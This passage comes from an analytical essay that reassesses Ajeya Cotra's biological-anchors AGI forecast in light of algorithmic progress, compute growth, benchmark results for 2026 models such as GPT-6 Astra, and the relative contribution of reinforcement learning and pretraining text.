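After six years, the forecast was too low by nearly three orders of magnitude. Roughly three-quarters of that gap comes from algorithms. Much of the rest probably comes from training runs getting longer, which neither forecaster had modelled.

Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By 2019, the best programs could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on a model that didn't exist yet, as many had on image recognition. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured speed can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy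 ones, which AlexNet's task had become.

Alexander thinks the anchors did little harm to the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He says that using only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same date. He supports his diagnosis with a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a forecast of AGI in about 2030.

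The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and this 5,000-fold reduction accounts for about half the change in the date. It came from a guess that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, combined with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. Because the 2030 date also depends on this much lower requirement, it doesn't show that growth rates explain the whole error.

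A date of arrival can't separate the two explanations by itself, because it depends on both the requirement and the speed of growth. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, ten years after GPT-3. With the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and then with the growth Alexander reports, the implied requirements are:

3e23 × 3.6^10 ≈ 1e29 FLOP

3e23 × 10.7^10 ≈ 6e33 FLOP

Once AGI exists, forecasters who know the actual growth rate will be able to work out roughly how much compute it took. Until then, past growth gives only a lower limit. If Astra isn't AGI, training AGI with 2020 algorithms and methods like OpenAI's probably requires more than 7e29 FLOP.

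The distinction between growth and anchors also depends partly on how a model counts algorithmic progress. Cotra's model counts better algorithms as a reduction in the computation that AGI needs. If algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected, then her estimate of that requirement was too high for every year after 2020.

The share of AI's progress that comes from algorithms is uncertain. Alexander's numbers imply a little under half, counted in orders of magnitude, while *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 60% or 80%.

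One of Alexander's arguments about the anchors seems wrong. He rules out Cotra's shortest horizon because models can now do tasks that take people hours, but the length of those tasks is METR's time horizon, not Cotra's horizon length. If anything, a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can still do such tasks is evidence for short horizons.

### What the largest models can do

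*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that METR found a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% chance of success for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. At an 80% chance of success, *My picture of the present in AI* puts the time horizon of the best public models when it was written at only a bit over an hour.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Latent.Space's reviewers used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra's output on practical work and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer that could choose and train other models, find and fix faults in whole systems, and direct other agents. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is harder than any test problem.

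Astra's most relevant result for Cotra's argument may be its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). These games are smaller than the hour-long puzzle Cotra had proposed as a test of short horizons, but the result counts against her early doubt that gradient descent on short tasks would produce a quick learner.

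Cotra's test was a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which hasn't happened, although Latent.Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says AGI is here. Part of the delay may be because businesses need time to change how they work. Another likely reason is that models are still weak at learning on the job. A new employee may be of little use for a month but very good after a year, having learned which customers complain and which machine jams. A game, a mathematics problem or even a 16-hour programming task ends too soon to show whether a model can improve like that. Byrnes's point that GPT-3 stopped learning when its training ended is about this ability.

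### Was one lifetime too little?

The lifetime anchor was clearly too low for the algorithms of 2022 and 2023. PaLM was trained with nearly three lifetimes of computation and GPT-4 with about 20, but neither could do most of what an educated adult can.

The models' shortfall is unlikely to come from missing knowledge that can be found in books, since they were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the lifetime anchor were too low mainly because it leaves out the thinking behind written culture, training models on the results of that thinking should have made up most of the difference. The shortfall more likely came from how the models learn, or from a lack of skills that people don't write down.

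A brain-like algorithm might still need only 1e24 FLOP, as Byrnes believes. On this view, the raw figure is where the requirement could end up as algorithms improve, and models should become steadily more capable for the same amount of computation, as they have so far. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a statement from Anthropic that its leading models mostly use no more than 1e26 FLOP, and adds that this includes reinforcement learning. That is less than a quarter of what Grok-3 took in 2025. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 and that the largest may have used more. Nesov guesses 3e26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5e27 for a bigger model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

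Cotra's adjusted figure did better. It implied that AGI would become possible with about the effective compute that developers reached in 2024 or 2025. They didn't build AGI then, but within two years they had models that could do a day or more of skilled work. Her estimate also had a very wide spread, so a miss of two or three orders of magnitude would not be surprising.

If the adjusted figure is about right, most of the remaining weaknesses should disappear with modest further scaling. Two more years of 10.7-fold growth would bring the largest run to about 8e31 effective FLOP. If a model of that size still couldn't learn a job over several months, that would be strong evidence that the figure was too low or that the missing ability doesn't come from scaling.

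Either way, the evolution anchor looks far too high as an estimate of what developers need. A fair comparison should include their experiments and failed runs, which are the nearest thing they have to evolution's search. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. But even if the whole industry had used 10,000 times as much computation as Astra's training, that would be 9e30 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the anchor. This gap is not evidence against Cotra's estimate of how much computation evolution did, because developers started with text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

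### Text in every run

All the language models in this record learned from human writing, so we can't tell from their training how much computation a machine would need without inherited culture, or how much the text has saved. A forecaster could conclude from Astra that 900 lifetimes of computation are nearly enough for AGI, either on their own or only when combined with the written results of 117 billion lives.

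If AI progress has come mostly from training on human text, it should slow as the supply of text runs out, first in work that people have documented badly. Epoch AI estimated that there was enough public text for an efficient training run of about 3e28 FLOP, about 30 times Astra's total.

Reinforcement learning complicates this prediction, because a model that practises can improve without new text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes it possible to see how much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that companies limit their progress partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives several models' losses beside their scores on a capability index:

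| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but it scored 15.5 points higher after much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than either, but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also predicted text almost equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI acted on the higher returns to post-training, the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had focused on post-training.

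These gains weaken the claim that further progress depends on more text. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could have done without text from the start, because every one of these models began its practice after pretraining, as R1-Zero did. People also wrote many of the problems and decided what counted as a good answer.

A better test would hold pretraining fixed while increasing the amount of practice. If a model's abilities kept rising until practice had used, say, 100 times as much compute as pretraining, the inherited text would look like a starting point that a learner can far surpass, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go. If its abilities levelled off, and a model pretrained on more or better text levelled off higher, the text would be setting the limit.
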